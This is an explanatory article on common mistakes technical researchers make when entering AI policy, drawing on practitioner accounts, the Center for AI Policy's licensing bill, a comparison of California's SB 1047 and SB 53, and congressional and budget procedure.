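# Common mistakes technical researchers make when they move into AI policy work

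## What changes when a technical researcher moves into AI policy?

AI policy means making authoritative decisions about artificial intelligence, from which chips a company may sell abroad to how a city government may use software. Officials make most of these decisions, and "officials" here includes legislators and their staff, ministers, civil servants and regulators. Think tanks, companies, campaign groups and academics study the decisions or try to influence them.

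Technical researchers, meaning people who trained in machine learning, computer science or another quantitative field and then worked in research or engineering, move into policy partly because so many policy decisions depend on technical detail. Those who train, hire and advise them largely agree on what goes wrong. The newcomers bring habits that served them well in research but work poorly in policy.

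### The kinds of policy work

Policy work covers several jobs whose daily tasks can have little in common. Miles Brundage (2024), who managed a policy team at OpenAI when he wrote his career advice, divides the field into research, implementation and engagement, and notes that a single team may do all three. For someone arriving from a lab, the most important distinction is whether the job is to study a policy, push for one, or serve the people who decide.

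Policy research is the policy work most like technical research. A researcher at a university or think tank might work out how an international body for AI could function, or whether a regulator could enforce a proposed testing rule, and publish the answer. Advocates try to get officials to adopt a particular policy, so they start from a position and need an audience.

Inside government, the researcher works for somebody else. Remco Zwetsloot runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks. He pointed out to Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* (May 2026) that elected representatives set the direction, and that a staffer (an employee of a legislator or committee who advises on issues and often drafts text) isn't there to remake the world to their own taste. Government also has to carry out policies.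 *Technical governance*, a 2026 guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes building audits and model evaluations in that work, and a technical researcher doing it may still write code.

### Who does what in a legislator's office

In the US Congress, a newcomer deals mostly with staffers, and it helps to know each one's role. The Gerontological Society of America's *Congressional Staff* describes how a member's office divides the work. The chief of staff runs the office, assigns work and supervises the senior people. The legislative director watches the schedule of bills and recommends positions on them. Legislative assistants each analyse a set of issues, such as health or taxes, while legislative correspondents draft letters about pending legislation. *Capitol Hill staff 101*, a guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes both this hierarchy and a similar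 one for committees: a staff director at the top, then counsel and policy advisers, plus investigators who look into government programs and have no equivalent in a member's own office. Real offices vary more than either guide suggests. The Congressional Research Service sampled job advertisements that members placed between 2014 and 2021 and sorted them under 35 position titles.

Fellows are somewhat outside the usual congressional staff hierarchy. They come for a limited term, and according to Leadership Connect's *Congress staff definitions*, they research memos, draft questions for witnesses and help during hearings. In TechCongress' *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*, Joel Burke, who came through the organization's program for placing technologists in Congress, describes spending one day meeting constituents and another writing the background memo for a hearing. A fellowship is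 a quick way in because, according to IEEE-USA InSight, a publication for American engineers, a fellow in effect starts as a legislative assistant, a post that normally takes connections and years of low pay to reach.

A British MP's team is small. The staffing budget assumes a notional office of five full-time staff, according to a written answer to Parliament (Nichols, 2026, *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*), though many MPs employ more. The head of the body that sets these budgets told the Speaker's Committee for the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority that some offices now have ten or more people, which he linked to part-time contracts (*IPSA's Main Estimate and Business Plan 2026-27*, 2026). Median pay is £30,900 (Nichols, 2026, *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority and Members*). Casework (helping individual constituents with their problems) has grown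 in volume and complexity since the 2024 election.

Many congressional offices can't spare anyone to follow AI full time. A legislative assistant who handles technology usually handles other subjects too, so a technical proposal tends to go to a capable generalist who has a few minutes for it.

### How the two jobs differ

Kumar Garg worked in a White House science office before he moved to Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors on science funding. He told Schneider that he had seen "no good correlation" between how good a scientist someone was and how good they were at policymaking. He said a scientist can get a long way by running a lab as a small dictatorship, whereas the skill in government is working out why a particular person won't go along with an idea and what would persuade them. This is one man's impression of his colleagues, but it suggests that the two jobs reward different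 skills.

The first change is in what counts as success. A research project succeeds when it produces a new, correct result, and a publication is decent evidence that it did. In policy, a 75-page report is an output that matters only through who uses it and to what end, according to Todd Moss, a former State Department official who now runs a think tank on energy poverty. He made the point in May 2026 in *Launchpad*, a newsletter from the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Policy work may also achieve only a fraction of what the researcher wanted. A technologist writing some years ago for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, advised colleagues to treat ten percent of an objective as a victory and come back later for the next ten.

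Many policy people don't work backwards from an outcome either. Zwetsloot tells of a tech entrepreneur who found the idea too obvious to need a name. Three months after moving to Washington, the entrepreneur said he understood, because he kept meeting people who had a portfolio of topics but no particular change in mind.

Credit also works differently. Brundage warns that fair credit, in the academic sense, is uncommon in policy. Many documents list no authors, or carry the name of a policymaker who drew on the work of many unnamed staff, and a person's contribution may be one part of a much larger text. Moss prefers this, because he wants policymakers to own the changes he has argued for. This need not ruin a career, because employers, Brundage says, know how the system works. He suggests keeping a private record of the things one has "fingerprints" on.

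Policy work moves both faster and slower than research. Brundage's research projects typically took months. Garg describes new fellows learning that they have two hours to produce a document, and that an important person will then present its contents as their own view. He also describes what his colleagues called "water on stone", effort that shows no progress for years until the official blocking it leaves. Timing matters in a way it rarely does for a scientific result. Brundage thinks many AI policy papers come too early, when they are too abstract for anyone to act on yet, or too late, after the decision has been made, and that a paper published in February may be worth less than the same paper in January. Some deadlines are hard to see from outside. For example, work on the next federal budget begins many months before the president receives it.

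A move into policy can also limit what a researcher publishes. Academics can generally write what they like, but Brundage notes that this is harder in government or at a company, because readers may take a paper for the organisation's official position. Even at a think tank, much of the work can be private. Moss says that most of his work consists of one- and two-page memos, each written for one particular person and never released.

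The last difference, and perhaps the least familiar, is how mistakes are discovered. In research, a reviewer or a rival who can't reproduce the result usually finds the mistake, whereas a mistake in a rule often surfaces when somebody profits from it. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, it set a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. 80,000 Hours uses the case to show how a policy with broad support can still fail in its aim because of a technical definition. Another gap in the controls let companies use restricted chips remotely, through the cloud. The House of Representatives did not vote to close that gap until January 2026, when the measure passed 369 to 22.

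A rule can change between being written and being applied, even when everyone acts in good faith. Neil Chilson, a software engineer turned lawyer who served as chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that the law a legislature passes is not quite the law that an enforcer applies, a court interprets or a company's compliance officer tries to follow. Some errors can be caught early. A Florida bill would have banned data centers within five miles of schools or homes, and when Chilson had an AI model map the places where building would remain legal, there were none.

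### Five reported mistakes

Most people who describe the mistakes technical researchers make in policy have seen them up close. Some direct fellowships, like Zwetsloot, and some are former officials, like Garg, Chilson and Moss. Career advisers such as Brundage and 80,000 Hours see people as they enter the field. Akash, an advocate, writes in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that before a 2023 trip to Washington he asked people with experience of policymakers what mistakes they had made. All of this is testimony, and none of them reports how often the mistakes occur. Their complaints fall into five groups.

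1. **Proposing the technically ideal measure, which nobody will sponsor.** In research, finding the best solution is the job. Moss says policy influence means getting the best available outcome from "a complete mess", and Chilson says a political problem calls for a coalition, that is, enough legislators and organised groups to carry the measure.
2. **Neglecting procedure and relationships.** A researcher can go far on knowledge of the subject alone. Chilson has seen real experts who don't know which committee to approach or what a good meeting with a staffer looks like, and TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?*, written by a security engineer, puts it flatly: "Policy careers are built on relationships."
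3. **Expecting arguments alone to persuade officials.** A seminar runs on the assumption that everyone in the room wants the right answer and will move if shown it. Both Zwetsloot and Chilson describe newcomers who think that once they have explained an idea properly, the other person will get on board.
4. **Overclaiming,** or stating a finding or forecast with more confidence than its evidence supports. Researchers write for peers who can check a bold claim and discount it, with the caveats a few pages further on; an official working from a one-page summary can do neither. Moss adds a related warning about people who arrive believing themselves the world's expert, and who he thinks seldom change policy.
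5. **Sharing information as freely as in research.** Openness is a virtue in science, and it builds a reputation. Moss says that an adviser who burns a relationship by being too public loses that channel for good.

A story from Zwetsloot illustrates several of these. When he was briefly at OpenAI in 2018, an engineer or scientist asked him over lunch why everyone acted as though policy were so complicated. Zwetsloot offered what he thought was a simple case, an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target. His colleague asked why the United States and China couldn't just sign a contract under which whoever sank an aircraft carrier by accident paid $5 billion and everyone moved on. The idea has some merit as mechanism design, but it leaves out everything that either government would want or fear, and who on either side would agree to sign.

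### Why employers want technical people anyway

The case for hiring technical researchers rests on problems like the chip threshold. Somebody has to know what a performance limit will catch, or what a model evaluation can and can't establish, and most generalists don't. 80,000 Hours reports far more open roles than qualified people, and says a bachelor's degree in computer science is often enough to be useful in Washington. An older report from Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress one of the most advised bodies in the world, but judged that it lacked the capacity and expertise to do its constitutional job on many emerging technologies. TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) welcomed the technical staff Congress had begun to hire and asked for many more. Another argument for hiring technical researchers is that a government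 without its own experts has to rely on the companies it is supposed to oversee.

In 2024 Brundage had the impression, which he called anecdotal, that the shortage was of senior researchers who could work alone and mentor others, while each job that came with supervision drew many junior applicants. A technical researcher new to policy can be senior in technical work but still need supervision in policy.

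In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalled recruiting in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. Many candidates knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, which made hiring them "really risky". It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a job-seeker with little policy experience concedes that someone who has worked in government is "a safer bet".

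Zwetsloot's answer was the Horizon fellowship. As he described it in 2023, fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works and how to write for policymakers, then spend a year or two in a government office or think tank. Horizon provides the funding, so the host gets a technical person without risking a salary. Garg thinks much of what fellows learn comes from the immersion. He says that two months into a fellowship, people ask him totally different questions from the ones they asked the summer before.

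## Why do technically sound proposals fail to win political support?

Suppose a machine-learning researcher wants to lower the chance that an advanced AI system causes a disaster. She lists the measures a government could take, estimates how far each would cut the risk, and picks the strongest, a ban on companies releasing very capable models without a government licence. Her paper sets out which models would need a licence and which tests they would have to pass. She leaves the rest to legislators in a paragraph on implementation near the end.

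A proposal that may be excellent as research often gives implementation only a paragraph, but implementation is most of the work for a legislator's office. Someone has to introduce the measure, someone has to bear its costs, and an agency has to run it under a legal power it may not yet have. A problem with any of these can defeat a bill even when its technical content is right.

### What each omission does to a bill

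A proposal needs a legislator to sponsor it, because only legislators can introduce bills. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that pressed Congress for binding AI safety laws. He found that most offices only want to back a bill they think has a good chance of passing, which depends on who else supports or opposes it. One of the most common questions in his meetings was "What does group X think about your policy?" A researcher who has spent a year on licensing criteria may never have asked other groups for their views.

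If a proposal doesn't estimate what compliance would cost, its opponents get to define the costs, and the first number a staffer sees will probably come from a trade association. The companies that would need a licence know they would be affected and employ people to fight the proposal, while the benefit is spread over a public that will mostly never hear of the bill. Green-Lowe put Meta's lobbying spending in 2024 at $24 million, compared with $20 million for the whole Civil Division of California's Department of Justice.

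The choice of agency matters more than it may seem to. CAIP's staff were asked so often which Cabinet department would run their proposed office that they sat down with the organisation charts of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the government's voluntary AI standards, isn't a regulator and had no interest in hosting enforcement, even though it looks like the natural home. CAIP learned this partly by talking to people who worked there, and concluded that Commerce would need a new office.

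Legal authority is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because an agency can do only what a statute allows. *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, "amend CIRCIA" to get AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents. CIRCIA is an Act of Congress, so only Congress can amend it. CAIP presumably meant that CISA should write rules under the Act, which it can do.

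### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP made the best-documented attempt to take an ambitious AI safety bill to Congress. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. In April 2024 it published its first model legislation (a bill drafted by outsiders for a legislator to adopt or adapt). *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a new federal administration for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, along with hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers.

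A revised version, the Responsible AI Act, followed in April 2025. Under the scheme announced by the Center for AI Policy (2025), a developer spending at least $1 billion on training a general-purpose system would hire an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were adequate. The new administration would review the audit, could demand further safeguards, and would then issue a permit to deploy. Large data centers would have to follow know-your-customer rules. According to Green-Lowe, wholesalers would report to the government when they sold 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.

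Green-Lowe already saw this measure as a compromise, though from outside it looks like an ideal that nobody will sponsor. He thought a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better, if anyone could enact and enforce it, but raising a ban or pause with staffers tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Proposing mandatory audits got him invited back. The 2025 version also relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, to appeal more to Republicans. The rewriting and the meetings suggest that CAIP did listen. But it kept the government's power to block a deployment, even though Green-Lowe judged that any binding duty on American developers lay "at the very edge of the Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians treat as respectable.

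CAIP also made more modest proposals. In its 2025 Action Plan, it asked Congress to protect employees of AI companies who report lawbreaking or dangerous models, and to set up programs for cybersecurity researchers and AI companies to develop good practices together. It also proposed requiring companies that train the most powerful models to do minimal safety planning and share their plans with the government. CAIP drafted model legislation on these subjects too.

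With at most ten full-time employees, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in under two years. Green-Lowe reports three cases in which an office accepted CAIP's edits to its draft bill. The edits included strengthening a safety office's powers, giving safety officials financial independence, and moving new authority to an agency able to use it. He did not name the offices because doing so would have breached Washington norms. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills and, at the invitation of several offices, submitted fifteen proposals for the annual defense and spending bills. But Green-Lowe's list of achievements does not include finding a member of Congress to introduce the licensing bill. The edits that offices accepted went into bills that already had a sponsor.

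None of the three edited bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed a Congress that passed almost nothing. A critic replied that many bills had passed as part of larger packages, but agreed that the session was unusually slow. Moderate bills to fund voluntary standards at NIST or give academics computing power had broad support, and they hadn't passed by then either. So the licensing bill's failure to pass is weak evidence that it was too ambitious.

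CAIP's closure is no better as evidence. The group shut in 2025 because it ran out of money. A former staff member said that nobody really knows how much it achieved, and blamed the lack of funds on some mixture of internal mistakes, including in hiring, and donors' reluctance to pay for advocacy. That account doesn't show that the licensing plan caused the closure. A better-run group might have got further with the same bill, or it might have met the same polite interest and found no sponsor.

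Green-Lowe also wanted the bill to be one that staffers already understood the next time AI alarmed Congress. He argues that when public warnings from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman alarmed Congress in spring 2023, the AI safety movement had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a political network to support one. Preparing for the next alarm is a reasonable purpose for a proposal nobody will sponsor today, but it depends on someone still being in Washington to hand the bill over. CAIP's staff left a package of internal documents for any successor.

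### SB 1047 and SB 53

Two California bills offer a closer comparison, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), SB 53 was the first of the few state bills aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law.

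SB 1047 came from Wiener, an experienced legislator. After the veto, he said in a statement published by the California State Senate that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. The bill had a sponsor, an existing agency to administer it and carefully defined powers. It passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

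California's AI safety bill met organised opposition. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reports an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry, and Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the opponents. Green-Lowe adds that members of California's congressional delegation pressured Newsom after the legislature had passed the bill.

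The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the signed text of *SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. Both bills start from the same threshold, 10^26 computing operations used in training.

| Change | Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down fully before training begins | No such duty |
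| Dropped | Ban on release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Dropped | Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit; developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Dropped | New state body | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves regulations updating the thresholds | No board; Department of Technology sends the Legislature yearly recommendations |
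| Dropped | Data centers | Operators must identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Kept, altered | Who is covered | Models above the threshold that cost over $100 million to train, and some fine-tuned versions | Developers above the threshold; heavier duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Kept, altered | Safety document | Developer publishes a redacted safety and security protocol | Large developer publishes a "frontier AI framework" and must follow it |
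| Kept, altered | Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Kept, altered | Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees whose job is to deal with safety risks |
| Kept, altered | Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation for a first harmful violation, 30% for later ones, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
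| Kept | CalCompute | Plan for a public computing cluster | The same |
| Added | Transparency reports | None | One with each new frontier model |
| Added | Internal use | No regular summaries | Large developers send the state summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Added | Local rules | No provision | Cities and counties may not write their own rules on the subject |

Nearly every provision in the "dropped" rows could have stopped or delayed a product, or created a regulator able to do so. Most of what remained requires companies to document and disclose information. The penalties also changed. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to $30 million for a repeat. The maximum under SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

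Wiener narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed the cuts. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million, and let the Attorney General adjust who was covered. Wiener dropped all of these provisions. By the end, the supporters included labor groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic. Two industry groups still opposed the bill outright, while the state Chamber of Commerce and two others opposed it unless Wiener amended it further.

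SB 1047 may have been too demanding, which would fit the two bills' outcomes and the pattern in the table. If so, it was too demanding for the governor and the industry rather than for the legislature, which was about as willing to pass it as SB 53. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on SB 53.

Newsom's stated reasons fit less well. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. His main objection was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and lacked an empirical basis. A year later he signed a law that kept the computing threshold and added a test of company size. Perhaps a crude threshold matters less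 when crossing it only means having to publish a document, or perhaps the threshold was never the decisive problem. A drafter who had answered the veto message point by point would have written a quite different bill from the one he signed.

The other reading, which the sequence of events supports, is that SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other academic and policy leaders. Its final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency and incident reporting. The policy-tracking firm MultiState wrote in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener, who amended SB 53 the next month to include its findings. The Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and names SB 1047 as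 one of the bill's inspirations. Without the veto, there would have been no such working group, and Newsom would have had no report of his own to cite.

That still doesn't show that the first bill was necessary. Nobody tried a transparency bill in 2024, and Newsom might have signed one. The year between the two bills also brought more capable models and a new federal administration. Both readings are probably partly right, in that SB 1047 brought the subject to the governor's attention, and he would not sign a bill until its heaviest provisions were removed. Planning to repeat this would be rash, because a governor who vetoes a bill has no duty to commission experts on the subject, and most defeated sponsors don't get a second attempt on such good terms.

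### Deciding what to give up

Practitioners recommend deciding before negotiations start which parts of a proposal are essential and in what order to concede the rest. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, uses carbon pricing as her example. A government can put a price on emissions through a tax, or through a cap on total emissions with tradable permits. An advocate who believes one of these is fundamentally flawed should refuse to accept it, but one who merely prefers the tax should be ready to accept the permits in exchange for a larger coalition. Advocates face the same choice over which industries to exempt, what to do with the revenue and how soon to start.

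The test is hard to apply because technical people can disagree about which parts of a bill are essential. Wiener, for example, dropped the audits from SB 53. If the law's purpose was to make companies commit publicly to safety practices and hold them to it, it can still do that, since the Attorney General can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. But if the purpose was to have someone independent check whether those practices work, the law lost its main way of doing so. A researcher ought to decide which of these she wants before the sponsor calls to ask whether the audits can go, because she will probably have an hour to answer.

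Accepting the weaker version can also have drawbacks later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI proposed writing SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law, then preempting (overriding) the states' own rules on the subject. A compromise that Californian advocates took as a first step could become the most that any state may require. But without SB 53, federal lawmakers would have had less to copy.

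The policies officials will consider can also change quickly. In 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI itself openly advocated licences for powerful models. Two years later, by Green-Lowe's account, Congress wasn't seriously discussing any binding safety requirement for developers. Then in June 2026 the White House used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The Institute for Law & AI called this a "de facto licensing regime". Audits also came back, in a draft federal bill. Under that bill, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, licensed third-party auditors would review whether companies follow their safety frameworks and whether their protections are adequate. Nothing connects the draft to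 CAIP's text, but the return of audits is a reason to keep the stronger version of a proposal on file after trading it away.

### Finding sponsors in both parties

Neither Californian bill had a Republican sponsor. LegiScan lists two Democrats on SB 53 and, in *Bill Texts* (2024), four on SB 1047. Wiener didn't need Republican sponsors because Democrats dominate the state's legislature. In Congress, however, control changes hands, and most bills need some votes from the other party to get through the Senate. A measure that only one party backed is also vulnerable when the other takes control.

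The usual cautionary example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which needed no votes in Congress and was cancelled by his successor. Some advocates think that working through a single administration also made Republicans hostile to the subject, when they had been fairly neutral before. Others, who had contacts among Republican staffers, found the hostility shallow and mostly directed at Biden. Green-Lowe, who took the second view, thought that advocates should have got some Republicans on record before pushing for the order. The practical advice is to find one named supporter in each party before asking anyone to enact a measure, and not to turn to the executive if legislators say no.

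The 2026 federal draft followed this pattern. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. A bipartisan bill also has to address both parties' demands, and Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the draft would limit what states can do about AI. Someone who regards state laws as essential would have to decide whether gaining a sponsor from the other party was worth accepting that limit.

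### Bringing text that an office can use

Halfway through one of García Martínez's briefings, a parliamentarian interrupted to say, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now raises the ask, the specific action she wants the official to take, much earlier in the conversation. For a legislator, the most useful ask often includes draft wording, which staffers Akash met in 2023 requested.

A helpful bill can be just three pages long, and its wording needn't be perfect because in Congress the Office of Legislative Counsel tidies up the drafting. Writing a bill also forces its author to name the agency, the deadline and the penalty, which exposes gaps while they are still easy to fix. CAIP offered its bill whole or in parts, and its *Model Legislation* (2025) page included a two-page summary, a section-by-section explanation and a cost estimate alongside the full text. Garg wanted a similar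 package for the White House. In *You're probably underestimating what you can contribute*, Zwetsloot quotes him as wishing that every think tank would send him its ideas with the sentence the president would say, the logic of the policy, appendices for making it bigger or smaller, and the phone numbers of experts to call.

Suppose a security researcher recommends that developers promptly disclose any theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights, or copying of them, counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report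 under that clause.

She first looks for a legislator to introduce her proposal. The Assembly's privacy committee passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, so one of its members would be a sensible choice, ideally with a co-author from the other party who worries about foreign espionage. The member will want to know what others think of the idea, so before the meeting she asks a couple of developers, the main trade associations and the groups that sponsored SB 53.

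The Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports under SB 53, and the law exempts them from public-records requests, which addresses one objection companies are likely to raise. Providing the legal power would take only a small amendment to delete the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the first item in the definition of a critical safety incident. The 15-day deadline would then apply automatically, as would the Attorney General's power to seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report.

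She needs a cost estimate she can defend. If the new wording covered twenty incidents a year and each took a state analyst two days, that would be forty working days, a fraction of one full-time job. The twenty is a guess, so she checks it with people who run security at AI companies. They may well tell her that "unauthorized access" would also cover an employee who opened the wrong folder, and that the true figure is in the hundreds.

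So her first fallback is to cover only the copying of weights and leave out mere access. Her second is to use wording from SB 53's whistleblower section, which defines the same kind of incident slightly differently and also counts "damage to, or loss of, property". She could propose moving those words into the main definition, where "property" includes intangible property. She would need a lawyer to tell her whether a company has "lost" weights if it still holds a copy. She can bargain over the deadline, the penalty and the range of companies. The one thing she shouldn't trade is the requirement that the report arrive before anyone is hurt, because the amendment does nothing without it. If Congress preempts the state law, she can take the same wording to whoever is drafting the federal definition of a serious safety incident.

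## How much do procedure and relationships matter?

The security researcher now has her wording, a cost estimate and a list of concessions. If she takes them to Congress, she has to reach someone who can use them while the text can still be changed. Practitioners who say researchers neglect procedure mostly mean this part of the job.

### A bill in committee

She can influence a bill most easily before it is introduced, when the sponsor's staff can rewrite any line without asking permission. After introduction, the bill goes to the committee that covers its subject, which depends partly on the bill's wording. A duty to report incidents to the Commerce Department might send a House bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee or the Science Committee. If the bill also includes criminal penalties, the Judiciary Committee may claim jurisdiction over part of it, and that committee has its own chair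 and its own backlog of bills.

A committee's chair decides whether the committee spends any time on a bill. Most bills get none and go no further. So if a bill's sponsor doesn't sit on the committee, the researcher supporting it needs another ally who does.

If the chair holds a hearing, an outsider can testify, submit a written statement for the record, or suggest a question for a member to ask a company's witness. The question may well be the most useful, because the company has to answer it in public.

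The committee then amends the bill and votes on it in a meeting called a markup. The chair usually circulates a revised text first, after private talks with the senior member of the other party, so most of the bargaining happens before the public meeting. An outsider can still get an amendment considered, but only if a member of that committee offers it, and a staffer who first sees the wording the night before the markup will probably say no. The committee may also write a report explaining what it meant. Agencies read these reports when they apply the law, so someone who has lost the argument over a definition might still get a helpful example into the report.

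After that, there are fewer chances to change a bill. In the House, the Rules Committee normally decides which amendments reach the floor. In the Senate, party leaders and the bill's managers control most of what gets a vote. When the two chambers pass different versions, senior members and their staff settle the differences, often by choosing between the two existing texts, and a new idea at that point is months too late. Leaders fold many measures into a large bill that has to pass, such as the annual defense bill, instead of moving them separately. The larger bill's deadlines then matter most, and offices start collecting proposals for it months before anyone votes.

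### The budget starts early

A law can create a program without funding it. Congress authorises programs through committees like the ones above and appropriates money separately through the Appropriations Committees. If a researcher persuades the Senate Commerce Committee that NIST needs more people to test AI models, its members can write the testing duty into law but can't fund it. NIST's money comes through the appropriations subcommittees for commerce, justice and science.

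The budget process also has its own calendar. The table shows the usual dates for the fiscal year 2029 budget, though they often slip. That fiscal year begins on October 1, 2028.

| When | What happens | What an outsider can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2027 | The White House budget office and the agencies begin planning | Almost anything, including which questions the budget office asks an agency |
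| Summer 2027 | Agencies assemble their requests and submit them around September | An agency's program staff can still add or enlarge an item |
| Autumn 2027 | The budget office reviews the requests and returns its decisions around late November | Little, though an agency can appeal |
| February 2028 | The president sends the budget to Congress | Nothing in the document itself |
| Early spring 2028 | Appropriations subcommittees hold hearings and collect requests from members | A member can ask for an amount or for particular wording |
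| Late spring and summer 2028 | The committees mark up the spending bills | Small changes, through a committee member |
| October 2028 | The year begins, often on stopgap funding | How the agency uses the money it gets |

Suppose someone publishes a careful paper in December 2027 showing that NIST needs ten more evaluators. The paper is too late for the president's budget that comes out in February, because the budget office has already sent its decisions back. Someone who knows only the February date would think the paper was two months early. The paper can still reach Congress in time, but only if its author knows to send it to the appropriators.

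Garg learned about the spring start by asking. When a new budget came out, he would ask colleagues how a particular idea had got into it, and they told him that a budget examiner at the Office of Management and Budget wrote the first draft. He told Schneider that he then invited the examiner for coffee and found that work on the following year's budget was already under way. The examiner asked him, "Are there any questions you'd like me to ask the agency?" This was a useful offer, because an agency has to answer questions from the person who drafts its budget.

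### What each office counts as success

Finding out what an office is trying to achieve is harder than looking up a deadline. Garg used to quiz his White House team, most of whom came from research, on what each office in the building did and what its staff would count as success.

The Office of Public Engagement, for example, would fly in sixty mayors to meet White House aides. When Garg asked what the visit was meant to achieve, he learned that the visit itself was the goal. The office needed the mayors to have a good day and people to talk to them, so he got the guest list and prepared pitches for the mayors he wanted to reach. The speechwriters didn't want a policy expert editing their words, but they did want striking facts. After he supplied a few, they came back for more before the State of the Union address. He showed the communications team a picture of the president in front of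 a massive wind turbine before presenting the policy.

A technical researcher would probably have sent all of these offices the same six-page brief. The underlying research can stay the same, but a budget examiner needs a number and a speechwriter needs one sentence that will pass a fact-check. Garg was describing the occasions when adapting to each office worked, in a White House where he already had a job, so his stories are better evidence of how offices differ than of how often an outsider can use those differences.

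He also says that Timothy Geithner, a former Treasury secretary, would ask before a meeting whether it was a "we care" meeting or a "we decide" meeting. Officials hold many meetings to show that they are paying attention to a problem nobody can yet solve. A researcher who explains her proposal at one of these may get an hour of warm, intelligent questions and wrongly conclude that officials will act on it.

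### Why cities shelve their own results

The clearest measurement of how routine can outweigh evidence comes from city government. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to official letters and emails. One trial tested a simpler letter to people with unpaid traffic fines. Conditions for using the results were close to ideal, because city staff had helped design the messages, the cities had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, and the changes cost little.

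The cities went on to use the tested version in 27 percent of cases. They adopted 30 percent of the messages that clearly worked and 25 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. They were much more likely to adopt a message if they had already been sending one of that kind. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where the trial had reworded an existing communication, but they kept only 6 of the 52 communications that the trial had created. That is a gap of 55 percentage points, while academics and people who work in such units had expected about 11.

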